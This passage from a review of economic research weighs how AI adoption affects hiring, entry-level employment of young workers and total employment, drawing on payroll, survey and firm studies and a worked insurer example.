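*Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Acemoglu, Autor, Hazell and Restrepo, 2022) found both patterns before chatbots became common, using US job advertisements from 2010 onwards. According to Liu and Webber's summary, workplaces more exposed to AI reduced hiring for non-AI jobs, but employment and wages in whole industries and occupations showed no effect.

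*Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation* (Babina, Fedyk, He and Hodson, 2024) measured a firm's investment in AI by the share of its employees who listed AI skills on their résumés. Kharazian and colleagues report that firms investing more had faster growth in sales and employment.

Acemoglu and his co-authors looked for workplaces where AI could do part of the existing work, while Babina and her co-authors looked for firms that employed AI specialists, who often develop new products. AI can take over existing work and lead to new products in the same firm. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) found that demand for labour fell between 2010 and 2023 in tasks more exposed to AI. But *How artificial intelligence impacts the US labor market* (Murray) reports that firms that adopted AI also grew, and that exposed jobs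 did not decline relative to other jobs.

### Growth that began before or with adoption

Adopters in the Ramp data were already growing faster before they adopted AI, which can distort comparisons with firms that never adopted it. Compared with those firms, light spenders seemed to gain 6.5% and heavy spenders 12.6%. Compared with later adopters, the figures were −0.6% and 10.2%. Earlier growth therefore explains all of the apparent gain at light spenders but only about a fifth of it at heavy spenders.

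Growth that starts at the same time as adoption is harder to rule out. A startup that has just raised money may buy AI tools and begin recruiting in the same month. Its headcount before then would look like a later adopter's, so comparing the two would attribute to AI the hiring that the new money paid for. Venture capital investors had backed 34% of Ramp's adopters but 9.5% of the firms that never adopted. Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues also found, in *Adopting and investing in AI* (2026), that AI users in the euro area were more likely to expect rising sales and investment.

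Kharazian and colleagues' measure of spending could make the problem worse. It divides spending in the first three months by headcount before adoption, so a firm that hires quickly in those months buys more licences and is more likely to count as a heavy spender. Comparing firms that raised money in the same quarter would be a better test.

Together, the Ramp and Danish central bank studies suggest that firms' earlier growth partly explains the unchanged or faster hiring at adopters, because Bonin and colleagues found a shortfall at adopters after accounting for that growth.

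### New products or lower labour costs

A firm's reason for using AI seems to affect whether it hires. In the ECB survey, the positive result came mainly from firms that used AI for research, development and innovation. Firms that used it to reduce labour costs hired less and laid off more people, but only 15% of AI users gave that reason. This result and the finding by Babina and her co-authors suggest that growth at adopters often comes from firms using AI to develop something new.

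A firm's reason for adopting is probably the most useful distinction for operational work. An insurer that automates claims handling is more like the 15% that want to cut labour costs than like a software company developing a product, so the average for all adopters is a poor forecast of its hiring. These cost-cutting firms may also be in trouble for other reasons, although Lebastard and Sondermann adjusted for changes in profit and sales.

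The earnings calls only partly support this explanation. In 2015, about 80% of the companies that talked about using AI used it only in products for customers. By the end of 2025, about 20% used it only internally and 46% used it both internally and in products, and employment at adopters was growing more slowly than at similar companies. But before ChatGPT, when product use was more common, adopters had slower revenue growth and no clear gain in employment.

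### Firm size and time since adoption

Firm size can't explain why some studies find growth and others find a decline. The ECB economists found more hiring at small firms that use AI, and the firms that spent heavily on AI in Ramp's data were also small. But in Denmark, small adopters accounted for the whole shortfall.

Firm size helps explain why some studies find no effect. The ECB and Danish central bank studies found no effect on total employment at large firms. Rice and Guerrini found a clear slowdown of 1.9 points a year among the middle third of their adopters by assets, but not among the largest third.

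The length of a study has a similar limitation as an explanation, because a longer study is more likely to find a difference, but the difference could be in either direction. The shortfall that the Danish central bank found was still growing in 2025, so Humlum and Vestergaard, whose data end in 2024, may have stopped too early to see the full effect. But the gain at Ramp's heavy spenders also grew with time.

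### Light use and incomplete employment data

A study that counts every firm with a few chatbot users as an adopter will probably find little effect on hiring. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that 70% of euro area firms used AI in late 2025 but only 7% used it intensively. The ECB and Ramp studies both found no difference in hiring for the broader or lighter group of users, but more hiring among heavy users.

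Stricter definitions of adoption can also make a negative result larger. In one version of their analysis, Rice and Guerrini found that employment growth was 1.4 points lower at adopters. The gap grew to 2.7 points when they kept only the statements that the language model classified with at least 90% confidence. Light use therefore explains some of the null results, but heavy users may also differ more from other firms in ways unrelated to AI.

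The source of the employment data matters less than one might expect. Revelio weights its data to correct for the uneven coverage of online profiles, but a small firm whose two claims clerks have no profiles will still appear to have no clerks. Payroll records don't have this problem. The Ramp study used profiles and found growth at adopters, while the Danish central bank's study used payroll records and found a shortfall, which suggests that profiles might make adopters look better.

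Two other comparisons count against that explanation. The Copilot researchers also relied mostly on online profiles but found less hiring, and the two Danish teams reached different results using the same payroll register. Linking Ramp's spending data to payroll records would show directly how much the use of profiles affects the results.

### Why two Danish teams disagree

The Danish teams studied the same country with the same payroll register, so their disagreement must come from their choice of firms, definitions, methods or dates.

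| | Humlum and Vestergaard | Bonin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who reported AI use | Workers | Firms |
| Adopters | Workplaces that encouraged chatbots by late 2024 | Firms that first used AI in 2023 |
| Comparison group | Workplaces that did not encourage chatbots | Firms that reported no AI use |
| Coverage | Workplaces with staff in 11 exposed occupations | Firms in all kinds of industries |
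| Allowance for earlier growth | One trend for adopters as a group | A separate trend for each firm |
| End of the data | December 2024 | Late 2025 |
| Employment at adopters | No difference | 6% below trend after two years, 11% by late 2025 |

The studies' end dates explain only part of the disagreement. The central bank's researchers found that the shortfall had already reached about 6% by the end of 2024, while Humlum and Vestergaard found none at that point.

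The comparison groups probably matter more. At workplaces with no chatbot policy, tool or training, 41% of workers had used a chatbot for work and 7% used one every day. Where employers encouraged chatbots but did nothing else, the figures were 76% and 18%. If a workplace needed 10% fewer people when everyone used a chatbot daily, and the reduction were proportional to the share of daily users, the 11-point difference would reduce staffing by only 1.1%, too little for Humlum and Vestergaard to rule out. Some workplaces may also have begun encouraging chatbots shortly before the survey, leaving little time for hiring to change.

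The way a study handles trends could also hide an effect. Humlum and Vestergaard's yearly estimates allow adopters to follow a different trend, which they calculate from the whole period, including the months after ChatGPT's release. If AI reduced employment a little more each month, part of that decline would look like an ordinary trend. The central bank's researchers calculated their trends only from 2021 and 2022, which avoids this problem but makes their results depend heavily on two unusual years.

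Saved labour alone also doesn't easily explain the size of the shortfall in the central bank's study. Exposed occupations made up roughly 22% of adopters' jobs, so if AI had saved 10% of the labour in those occupations, the firms would have needed only about 2% fewer people overall.

Humlum and Vestergaard's result is therefore good evidence that encouraging workers to use chatbots had not changed staffing much by the end of 2024, but weaker evidence about firms that redesign a workflow around AI. The central bank's study is better at detecting a gradual fall in hiring but more likely to produce a false AI effect from an ordinary slowdown. Applying its method to Humlum and Vestergaard's workplaces, with separate results for small and large firms, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the method.

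### Comparing the studies

Most of the declines in the table below are in exposed work or hiring, while the clearest gains are in a firm's total headcount. Humlum and Vestergaard are the main exception, because they measured hiring in exposed occupations and found no change. For an operational team, studies of hiring into similar jobs are more relevant than studies of total headcount, even when the headcount studies cover more firms.

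| Study | Design | Period | What it measured | Result at adopters or exposed firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and co-authors | More and less exposed US workplaces | From 2010 | Job advertisements | Fewer for jobs not involving AI |
| Babina and co-authors | Firms with more and fewer AI specialists | 2010s | Sales and headcount | Faster growth |
| Hampole and colleagues | Tasks with more and less AI exposure | 2010–2023 | Labour demand within firms | Lower in exposed tasks |
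| Raymond and Dillon | Firms with earlier and later contract reviews | To June 2025 | Technical hiring | 7.6% lower a year after a review |
| Bonin and colleagues | Danish adopters and non-adopters, relative to their own trends | 2021–2025 | Total employment | 11% below trend by late 2025 |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish workplaces that did and did not encourage chatbots | To December 2024 | Employment, hires and separations | No difference |
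| Rice and Guerrini | Matched listed companies | 2010–2025 | Growth in total headcount | 0.7 points a year slower after ChatGPT |
| Liu and Webber | US industries and firms with more and less AI adoption | September 2023 to November 2025 | Job postings | No meaningful difference |
| Lebastard and Sondermann | Euro area AI users and non-users | 2025 | Whether firms added staff | No difference overall, about 4% more likely at heavy users |
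| Bergeaud and colleagues | French firms with intensive AI use and other firms | Since late 2022 | Total employment | No significant difference |
| Kharazian and colleagues | Earlier and later US adopters | 2021 to February 2026 | Total headcount | 10.2% higher at heavy spenders, no clear change at light spenders |

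## Identifying who is no longer hired

When an insurer stops replacing the claims handlers who leave, nobody loses a job, but the people it would have hired are affected. No company keeps a list of those people, so researchers look for them indirectly. They compare how many young people work in jobs with high and low AI exposure, and they check whether companies that adopt AI hire fewer beginners.

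### Why a cut in hiring falls on young workers

The number of young workers in an occupation depends more on hiring than the number of older workers does, so the same percentage cut in hiring causes a much larger percentage drop among the young. Suppose an occupation has 100 workers aged 22 to 25 and 400 aged 30 to 49. Each year, 25 of the younger workers turn 26 and another 20 leave their employers, so employers must hire 45 to keep the group at 100. In the older group, 40 people leave and employers hire 40, while about as many people turn 30 as turn 50. If employers cut all hiring by 20%, the younger group loses nine people in a year, or 9%, and the older group loses eight, or 2%.

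A larger fall among young workers therefore doesn't prove that employers are singling out beginners, though some employers do have reasons to cut entry-level jobs first. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, explain that companies often hire people into entry-level jobs, train them in the company's routines and promote from within. A hiring freeze at such a company closes entry-level jobs, while existing employees keep theirs.

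AI may also be better at the work beginners do than at the work experienced people do. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) suggest in *Canaries in the Coal Mine* that AI replaces codified knowledge, learned from textbooks and written procedures, more easily than tacit knowledge, gained through experience. For example, a new claims handler mostly knows the written rules, while one with ten years' experience may also notice that a repair bill looks too high.

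### Why unemployment figures barely change

Someone who doesn't get a job in claims handling may take a different job, stay in education or stop looking. The unemployment rate counts only people who have no job and are looking for one. US statisticians also classify unemployed people by the occupation of their last job, so a graduate who has never had a job isn't counted under any occupation.

Meng and Chen used the Current Population Survey (CPS), the household survey behind the US unemployment rate, to compare January to October 2022 with July 2025 to September 2026. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 12% relative to other occupations, after subtracting the same comparison for people aged 30 to 49. The matching change in unemployment was 0.1 percentage points, indistinguishable from zero. The share of all 22- to 25-year-olds with a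 job barely changed, from 72.3% to 72.0%.

Unemployment among recent US graduates was 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, according to SIEPR. However, EPI's *Class of 2026* points out that unemployment also rose among young people without degrees, whose jobs are less exposed to AI on average, and concludes that AI is probably not the cause. This is decent evidence that AI didn't cause the whole rise, but weaker evidence about particular occupations, since some highly exposed jobs, such as customer service, often don't require a degree.

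A more direct measure is the rate at which young people start exposed jobs. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), economists at Anthropic, estimated in *Labor market impacts of AI* that for people aged 22 to 25, this rate was 14% lower after the release of ChatGPT than in 2022. They found no such fall among older workers and no systematic rise in unemployment in exposed occupations. The 14% fall is barely statistically significant, so its confidence interval runs from about zero to about 28%.

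Studies that compare exposed and less exposed occupations across all ages mostly find no clear fall in employment, but these results rule out little. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, note that US workers used generative AI for only about 4% to 6% of their hours between late 2024 and mid-2026, and reported saving 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours. Neither of the two CPS comparisons that Meng and Chen re-estimated was precise enough to rule out the possibility that employers had turned every hour saved into lower employment.

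### Payroll records from ADP

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for US employers. In the August 2026 revision of their paper, they follow the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers. The sample is large enough to follow young people in individual occupations, which household surveys can do only roughly.

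The researchers ranked occupations by how much of their work a language model could speed up and divided them into five groups. The most exposed group includes much operational work, such as customer service, bookkeeping, billing and insurance claims. Cleaners and construction labourers are in the least exposed group.

The study's best-known result compares workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed groups with those in the other three.

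| Employment at ages 22 to 25 | Two most exposed groups | Three less exposed groups |
|---|---:|---:|
| November 2022 | 100 | 100 |
| June 2026 | 89 | 110 |

Exposed employment fell by about 11% while the rest grew by about 10%. That left exposed employment 19% lower than if it had kept pace (89 rather than 110, with starting employment set to 100). By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and employment among those aged 35 to 49 in the exposed groups grew by about 10%.

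When a young person starts in a less exposed job instead of an exposed one, one group shrinks and the other grows. The 19% gap counts that change twice, so it shouldn't be read as the share of young people who lost their jobs. Take 1,000 young workers, with 570 in exposed jobs and 430 in less exposed ones, roughly the split in the ADP sample in 2022. If 50 of the 570 worked in less exposed jobs instead, the groups would have 520 and 480 people. Exposed employment would then have fallen about 18% relative to less exposed employment, although everyone still had a job. In the ADP data, total employment at ages 22 to 25 fell by only 1.9%.

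Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to hiring. After 2022, the hiring rate for young workers fell further in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed. Separation rates also fell, by at least as much in the more exposed occupations, whereas a wave of dismissals would have raised them. Base pay changed little by comparison. Employers could have adjusted bonuses or overtime instead, but the pay data don't include these.

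The decline among young workers has continued as AI has improved. Fortune (2026) reports that young workers' employment in jobs highly exposed to AI fell by 2.8% in the year to April 2024 and has fallen by more than 4% a year since. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 0.2% in the year to April 2026.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which updates the study every month, tracks customer service representatives separately. As of July 2026, employment had fallen since November 2022 among representatives aged 22 to 25 and those aged 26 to 30, and grown in every older group. An insurer with this pattern could keep its support team stable while hiring far fewer beginners. Among stock clerks, whose work is much less exposed to AI, employment trends varied little with age. But comparing two occupations can't show that AI caused the difference,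 and employers may also have moved entry-level support jobs abroad.

### Jobs that AI automates and jobs that it assists

Workers in two equally exposed occupations may use AI in different ways. To distinguish these uses, the researchers used Anthropic's data on conversations with Claude. In these data, a conversation is classified as automating if the user hands the task to Claude, and as complementary if the user works through it with Claude, for example to learn something or check a draft.

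Employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations where the automating share was one standard deviation higher. The difference was about four points at ages 26 to 30 and close to zero above 50. Complementary use had no clear relationship with young workers' employment, but was associated with employment growth about two points higher at ages 41 to 49.

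This is the study's most specific evidence that AI is involved, since higher interest rates wouldn't obviously hurt young people only in jobs where users hand tasks to a chatbot. It is still a correlation between occupations. The conversations come from one supplier's users, and the first set covers only its consumer application, so it misses, for example, models that an insurer has built into its claims software. Later data that include some business use gave similar results for young workers.

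The authors call their six findings "early, descriptive indicators" and say that they do not estimate the causal effect of AI.

### Tucker's government records

Government records show a decline of similar size. In *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) used US data that match workers to their employers and ranked industries in each state by AI exposure. Employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the most exposed fifth of industries over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. Employment of this age group was stable in less exposed industries.

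The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because it is measured as a share of the workforce, which had shrunk. If an industry with 100 young workers hires 40 a year, its hiring rate is 40%. If it later has 88 young workers and hires 35, the rate is still about 40%, although it hires five fewer people a year. An outsider therefore needs the number of beginners hired as well as the rate.

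Jobs that last only a few weeks make the role of hiring harder to measure. Someone who starts in January and leaves in February adds one hire and one separation but doesn't change headcount at the end of March. Meng and Chen used the same government series to split the relative decline in young workers' employment in exposed jobs into hires and separations. When all short jobs are included, hires account for about 19% of the net flow. When only people still employed at the end of the quarter count as hires, the share is about 62%. This difference doesn't contradict Tucker's finding that the number of hires fell, but it makes the division between hiring and departures less certain.

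### Objections to the payroll study

The estimates below compare employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. They come from a smaller set of firms for which ADP has data going back to 2018, and the difference between the two fifths is a different measure from the 19%.

| Adjusted for | Growth in the most exposed fifth relative to the least exposed |
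|---|---:|
| Nothing | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points |

Interest rates are an obvious alternative explanation because the Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Iscenko and Millet (2026) found that job vacancies in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022 and then fell sharply. They argue that this drop later reduced employment, as employers didn't replace people who left. They also warn that results for a narrow age band are very sensitive to hiring, as in the earlier example of a 20% cut.

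Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that exposed occupations are on average less sensitive to interest rates than others. Construction, for instance, is very sensitive to rates and has little exposure to AI. Adjusting for this sensitivity hardly changes the estimate, and the gap kept widening after rates peaked. However, their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and doesn't distinguish between young and old workers. Tucker gives interest rates a larger role, estimating that they may explain up to a quarter of the relative decline through mid-2025, though not the rapid fall in hires.

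The timing of the decline supports the critics on the first year or so. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen acknowledged that the decline became clear only in 2024 when they adjusted for changes at each firm, and that other factors probably caused at least part of the earlier decline. These firm-level estimates also changed when the researchers later processed the data differently, so they are weak evidence for any exact date.

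Trends before ChatGPT are a related problem. Exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic, partly because people could do the work from home. Their position relative to the least exposed occupations rose by about 13 points from 2018–2019 to mid-2020, then fell by about 30 points by mid-2026. The researchers argue that the first 13 points of the fall reversed the boom, which was over by November 2022, and that the other 17 took exposed occupations below their old position. This is a good argument that the fall was more than a return to normal, but it doesn't rule out other lasting changes that began in the pandemic. Tucker also found some evidence of shifts around the start of the pandemic.

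Remote work is one such change, since it may make beginners harder to train. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) found that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI exposure and junior hiring, but in the ADP data the link weakened only a little. The two studies used different records and definitions of a junior worker, so the disagreement remains open.

Adjusting for the share of workers with degrees makes the most difference, halving the estimate and leaving it no longer significant at the 5% level. Exposed jobs may have suffered because something other than AI hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic. Or AI may be replacing the kind of knowledge people learn at university, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure. It is hard to tell from the data which explanation is right, because no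 more than 35% of workers in any of the least exposed occupations are graduates, which leaves few similar jobs to compare.

The objection is less serious for operational work. In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, young people's employment still fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed, and the gap extended up to age 30. A general decline in demand for graduates wouldn't explain that pattern.

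National surveys show a smaller gap. The table compares ADP with the American Community Survey (ACS), a large government household survey, for 2022 to 2024.

| Most exposed relative to least exposed, ages 22 to 25 | ADP | ACS |
|---|---:|---:|
| All sectors | −13.2 points | −2.2 points |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 points | −21.3 points |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 points | +24.5 points |

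The overall ACS figure is not clearly different from zero. Part of the disagreement between ACS and ADP comes from a change in how the Census Bureau weighted the survey to allow for migration. ADP's sample also overrepresents large firms, and young people may have found exposed jobs at smaller firms outside it. Applying the 19% to the whole economy would therefore be a mistake. But the two sources agree closely on the sector that includes banks and insurers, where much operational work is done.

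The CPS provides only partial support. Meng and Chen found almost no relative decline in the CPS data before July 2025, and young people's employment in exposed jobs was still at its 2022 level in 2026. Their 12% gap arose because employment in the comparison groups grew. When they weighted every combination of occupation and state equally instead of adding up all workers, the gap shrank to about 2% and was no longer clearly different from zero.

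### The same pattern in earlier recessions

If the same pattern appeared before generative AI, it isn't enough to show that AI is the cause. Meng and Chen checked for the pattern in earlier periods by applying today's exposure ranking to US government records from around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009. The table gives their logarithmic estimates as percentages for the 21 states with data in all three periods.

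| Change in employment | 2001 and aftermath | 2008–2009 and aftermath | 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ages 22 to 24, exposed industries | −10% | −23% | −13% |
| Ages 22 to 24, other industries | +6% | −9% | +9% |
| Ages 35 to 44, exposed industries | −7% | −7% | +2% |
| Ages 35 to 44, other industries | −6% | −10% | +7% |
| Relative decline for the young in exposed industries | −15% | −18% | −16% |

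The last row compares the ratio of exposed to other employment among young workers with the same ratio among older workers. The result is almost the same in all three periods, including 2001 and 2008, before employers had chatbots. Employers evidently also cut entry jobs in office industries for reasons other than chatbots.

In the earlier recessions, older workers' employment fell in both kinds of industry. In the recent period, it did not fall in exposed industries, although the 2% rise is uncertain. The recent relative decline is also much larger than those in periods without a recession, so something unusual has probably happened since 2022.

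The pattern's link to exposure is less clear. When the researchers randomly shuffled the exposure scores among industries in the same broad sector, about 12% of the shuffles produced a result at least as extreme as the real one. A problem affecting whole sectors, such as finance or information, could therefore explain much of the pattern.

### Junior hiring at firms that adopt AI

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) compares firms, because comparing occupations can't show whether the employers that cut junior hiring were the ones using AI. It uses online profiles to follow junior and senior staff at more than 280,000 US firms. It counts a firm as an adopter if the firm had advertised a job for someone to build generative AI into its work, which 10,433 firms had done by March 2025.

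Junior employment followed similar trends at adopters and other firms from 2015 to 2022. It then fell at adopters, to about 9% below the comparison group after six quarters. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters than elsewhere and continued to do so. The decline in junior employment came from slower hiring, as separations of junior staff fell. Technical hiring also fell at firms that bought Copilot, mainly in junior coding jobs.

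The researchers also compared junior with senior staff inside the same firm and again found a decline of about 9%. This comparison removes the effect of anything that hits the whole firm equally, such as a drop in sales, but not of problems specific to junior staff at adopting firms, for example if those firms had hired too many beginners during the pandemic boom.

The decline began in early 2023, months after ChatGPT's release, when few firms could have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that employers stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over. If those expectations were too optimistic, some of the junior jobs should come back. The timing is more convincing when they measure it from each firm's first advertisement. Junior employment starts to fall about two quarters after that date and is 8% lower after eight quarters.

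This is compatible with the trials in which AI assistants helped beginners most. If ten beginners become 25% faster and the number of claims stays the same, the insurer needs only eight. Automating their simplest tasks reduces that number further. Beginners become more attractive to hire only if the tool also lets them do enough of the work that senior staff used to do. The researchers looked for this shift in job advertisements and found that adopters had removed exposed tasks from junior jobs but had not measurably added senior tasks to them.

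Other studies of adopters found different results. Entry-level headcount rose by 12% at the heavy AI spenders among Ramp's customers, although those were much smaller firms. In Denmark, young people's employment also fell in exposed jobs, but Humlum and Vestergaard found that the fall was not concentrated at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. Hosseini and Lichtinger's study, like Liu and Webber's study of job postings, tends to miss insurers that buy a finished claims model.

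### Who lost out in earlier waves of automation

Automation has sometimes harmed the people already in the job. In *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), Feigenbaum and Gross studied American telephone operators, most of them young women. Between 1920 and 1940, the telephone company AT&T installed mechanical switching in more than half of the US network, city by city. Existing operators bore most of the loss. Ten years later, they were more likely than comparable women to be in lower-paid work or out of work. Later generations of young women were as likely to have a job as before, because clerical and service work, such as typing and restaurant jobs, had grown.

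Industrial robots in Germany had the opposite effect. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) found that robots reduced manufacturing employment but that new service jobs offset the loss. Existing workers were more likely to stay with their employers, often in new tasks at the same plant. Most of the adjustment fell on young people entering the labour market, who found fewer openings in manufacturing and more in services. Some chose university over vocational training.

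*What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2023) followed employees of Dutch companies that invested heavily in automation between 2000 and 2016. These employees became more likely to leave and spent more time out of work. Over five years they lost roughly a tenth of one year's pay on average, and older workers lost more. The study covered only people already employed at the companies, so it does not show where later entrants to the job market found work. It also excluded banks and insurers.

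The outcomes probably differ partly because of how fast each change happened compared with normal turnover. AT&T switched a city's exchange to the new equipment all at once, which removed far more jobs than resignations could in a few weeks. The German plants could keep their staff and recruit fewer people. A support centre with high turnover can do the same, unless an AI agent takes over most of the work within a few months.

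The American and German cases also show that entrants can find other work when one kind of job shrinks. Young people's employment in less exposed jobs has grown in the ADP sample, which fits that pattern so far, but this growth doesn't show whether those jobs pay as well or lead to promotion.

### The cost of training fewer beginners

A company that hires fewer beginners today may run short of experienced staff later. Suppose the hypothetical insurer normally hires 20 beginners a year, and a quarter of them stay long enough to become senior examiners, which gives it five new senior examiners a year. If it hires only four beginners a year, it will eventually get one. The shortage won't appear for several years, so savings measured before then will be overstated.

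The insurer may recruit examiners from competitors instead. That works for one company, but if every insurer does it, they compete for a shrinking number of examiners, which raises pay. Each company also has a reason to leave training to others, because competitors can hire away the people it trains.

Two theoretical papers give further reasons for concern, though neither measures actual effects. Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, treat an apprenticeship as an exchange in which beginners do simple work in return for training. If AI does that work more cheaply, beginners have less to offer, and employers may no longer find it worthwhile to train them. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, argues that automating entry-level work can raise output at first but slow growth later, because fewer people learn from experienced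 colleagues.

The evidence for the training argument is indirect. In the ADP data, employment of experienced workers grew faster in occupations that rely more on tacit knowledge, even after adjusting for education. That suggests experience has kept its value, which would make a future shortage of experienced workers expensive, but it doesn't show that a shortage is coming. Generative AI has been in wide use for only about four years, so it is too early to observe most of the careers that would have begun in the jobs employers didn't fill.

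AI could also shorten training. The chat assistant that Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied helped new support workers catch up with experienced colleagues sooner. If a claims handler could learn the job in half the time, the insurer would need fewer beginners to produce the same number of examiners. But judging difficult claims takes more than speed on routine ones, and if a model closes all the simple claims, beginners have fewer to practise on.

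An insurer can watch for the problem before it becomes expensive by recording how many beginners it hires each year, how long they take to handle exceptions without help, and how many of its senior examiners it trained itself. If it increasingly has to recruit examiners from outside, it should subtract the extra pay and recruitment costs from the savings it credits to the model.

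## Working out the effect on total employment

Adding up the hires that individual companies avoided doesn't give the effect on total employment, because it leaves out the jobs gained and lost elsewhere. Total employment can even increase, if the net gain elsewhere is larger than the number of hires avoided.

### Why company results don't add up

Suppose the hypothetical insurer has one competitor. Each company employs 125 handlers, who close 300,000 claims a year and spend 40 minutes on each claim. The insurer introduces a model that cuts its handling time to 30 minutes per claim. It then lowers its prices and wins customers who make 100,000 claims a year.

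| | Insurer with the model | Competitor | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claims before | 300,000 | 300,000 | 600,000 |
| Claims after | 400,000 | 200,000 | 600,000 |
| Handlers before | 125 | 125 | 250 |
| Handlers after | 125 | 83 | 208 |

The insurer would have employed 125 handlers without the model too, so it avoided no hires. Employment stayed level there but fell by a third at the competitor, leaving the industry with 42 fewer people. A researcher who compared the two companies might wrongly conclude that AI protects jobs. Economists call a firm's growth at the expense of its competitors business stealing, and it adds nothing to total employment. Some of the growth at Ramp's heavy AI spenders may be business stealing.

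Company results can also exaggerate the loss, since the 42 people may find work elsewhere and lower prices can create new work. According to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, employment can rise if consumers respond to lower prices by buying much more, from the same sector or others, and new occupations can offset some of the losses. They warn that most theories compare the economy before and after a change but leave out the transition, when people may be unemployed or lack the skills for the available jobs.

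### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, provide a standard way to group these influences into three effects. The displacement effect is the fall in demand for workers when machines take over tasks that people used to do. The productivity effect is the rise in demand for people in the remaining tasks when cheaper production raises output and income. The reinstatement effect is the demand for workers created by new tasks in which people have an advantage over machines, such as auditing an AI agent's decisions.

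The calculation starts from the fact that total wages equal total income multiplied by labour's share of income. For small changes, the percentage growth in total wages is therefore about equal to the growth in income plus the growth in labour's share. Displacement lowers that share and reinstatement raises it, so

**growth in labour demand ≈ P − D + R**

where P is the productivity effect, D the displacement effect and R the reinstatement effect, all in per cent. The full version has two more terms. One covers shifts in spending between industries that use more or less labour, and the other covers changes in the cost of labour relative to machines.

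For example, suppose AI raises income by 3%, automation cuts labour's share of income by 4%, and new tasks raise that share by 1.5%. Labour demand, measured as total wages, then grows by 3 − 4 + 1.5 = 0.5%. If the average wage rises by 2%, employment falls by about 1.5%.

A model that costs only slightly less than the staff it replaces is the worst case for employment. It displaces as many people as a very cheap model would, but it hardly lowers prices, so the productivity effect is small.

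Acemoglu and Restrepo applied the method to US industries. They attribute slower employment growth in the three decades before their study to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, and to weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. Displacement and reinstatement are hard to measure separately because an industry's labour share shows only the difference between them. A stable share could mean that AI changed nothing, or that it removed and created a lot of work at the same time.

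### How much demand would have to grow

The productivity effect depends on how much more customers buy when prices fall. Suppose a model cuts labour per case by 20% in an activity where labour makes up 60% of the cost. The cost per case falls by 0.6 × 20%, or 12%. If the company passes on the whole saving, the price falls by 12% too.

Each case now needs only 80% as much labour, so employment stays level if the number of cases rises by 25% (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). Whether it does depends on the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity e is the same at every price, sales grow by a factor of 0.88^(−e). Setting this equal to 1.25 gives

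**e = ln 1.25 ÷ −ln 0.88 ≈ 1.75**

| Elasticity | Change in cases | Change in employment |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0% | −20% |
| 0.5 | +7% | −15% |
| 1 | +14% | −9% |
| 1.75 | +25% | 0% |
| 2.5 | +38% | +10% |

Demand for most operational work is unlikely to have an elasticity as high as 1.75. People may buy more insurance if it costs less, but claims handling is only part of the price. If it accounts for 10% of the premium, a 12% cut in its cost lowers the premium by 1.2%, and the elasticity of demand for insurance would have to be about 18 to keep all the handlers employed.

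The example also leaves out the cost of the machine-learning model. If this is 4% of the old cost per case, the price falls by only 8% and the required elasticity rises to about 2.7. In the theoretical model in *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026), a company automates a task only if computing, review and correction together cost less than a person. A company that just meets this condition needs fewer staff but saves almost nothing, so it has no reason to cut its price.

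Companies may keep part of the saving as profit, and if the price therefore falls by 6% instead of 12%, the required elasticity is about 3.6. But faster service can attract customers without a price cut, and the company that supplies the model also employs people.

Even when employment in the activity falls, customers have money left to spend elsewhere. With an elasticity of 0.5, an activity with 1,000 jobs loses about 147. Customers spend about 6% less on it in total, because the price falls by a larger percentage than sales rise. If they spend that money on things that take as much labour per dollar as the activity used to, the spending creates about 62 jobs. These offset less than half of the loss and may be in other occupations or cities.

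### Jobs at companies that don't exist yet

Many of the offsetting jobs may come from new companies, which comparisons of existing firms leave out. Esposito and Zhang argue that this makes early employment figures too pessimistic. An established company can automate its support desk immediately because it already has customers and a queue of requests, but someone who uses AI to build a new product has to find customers before hiring anyone.

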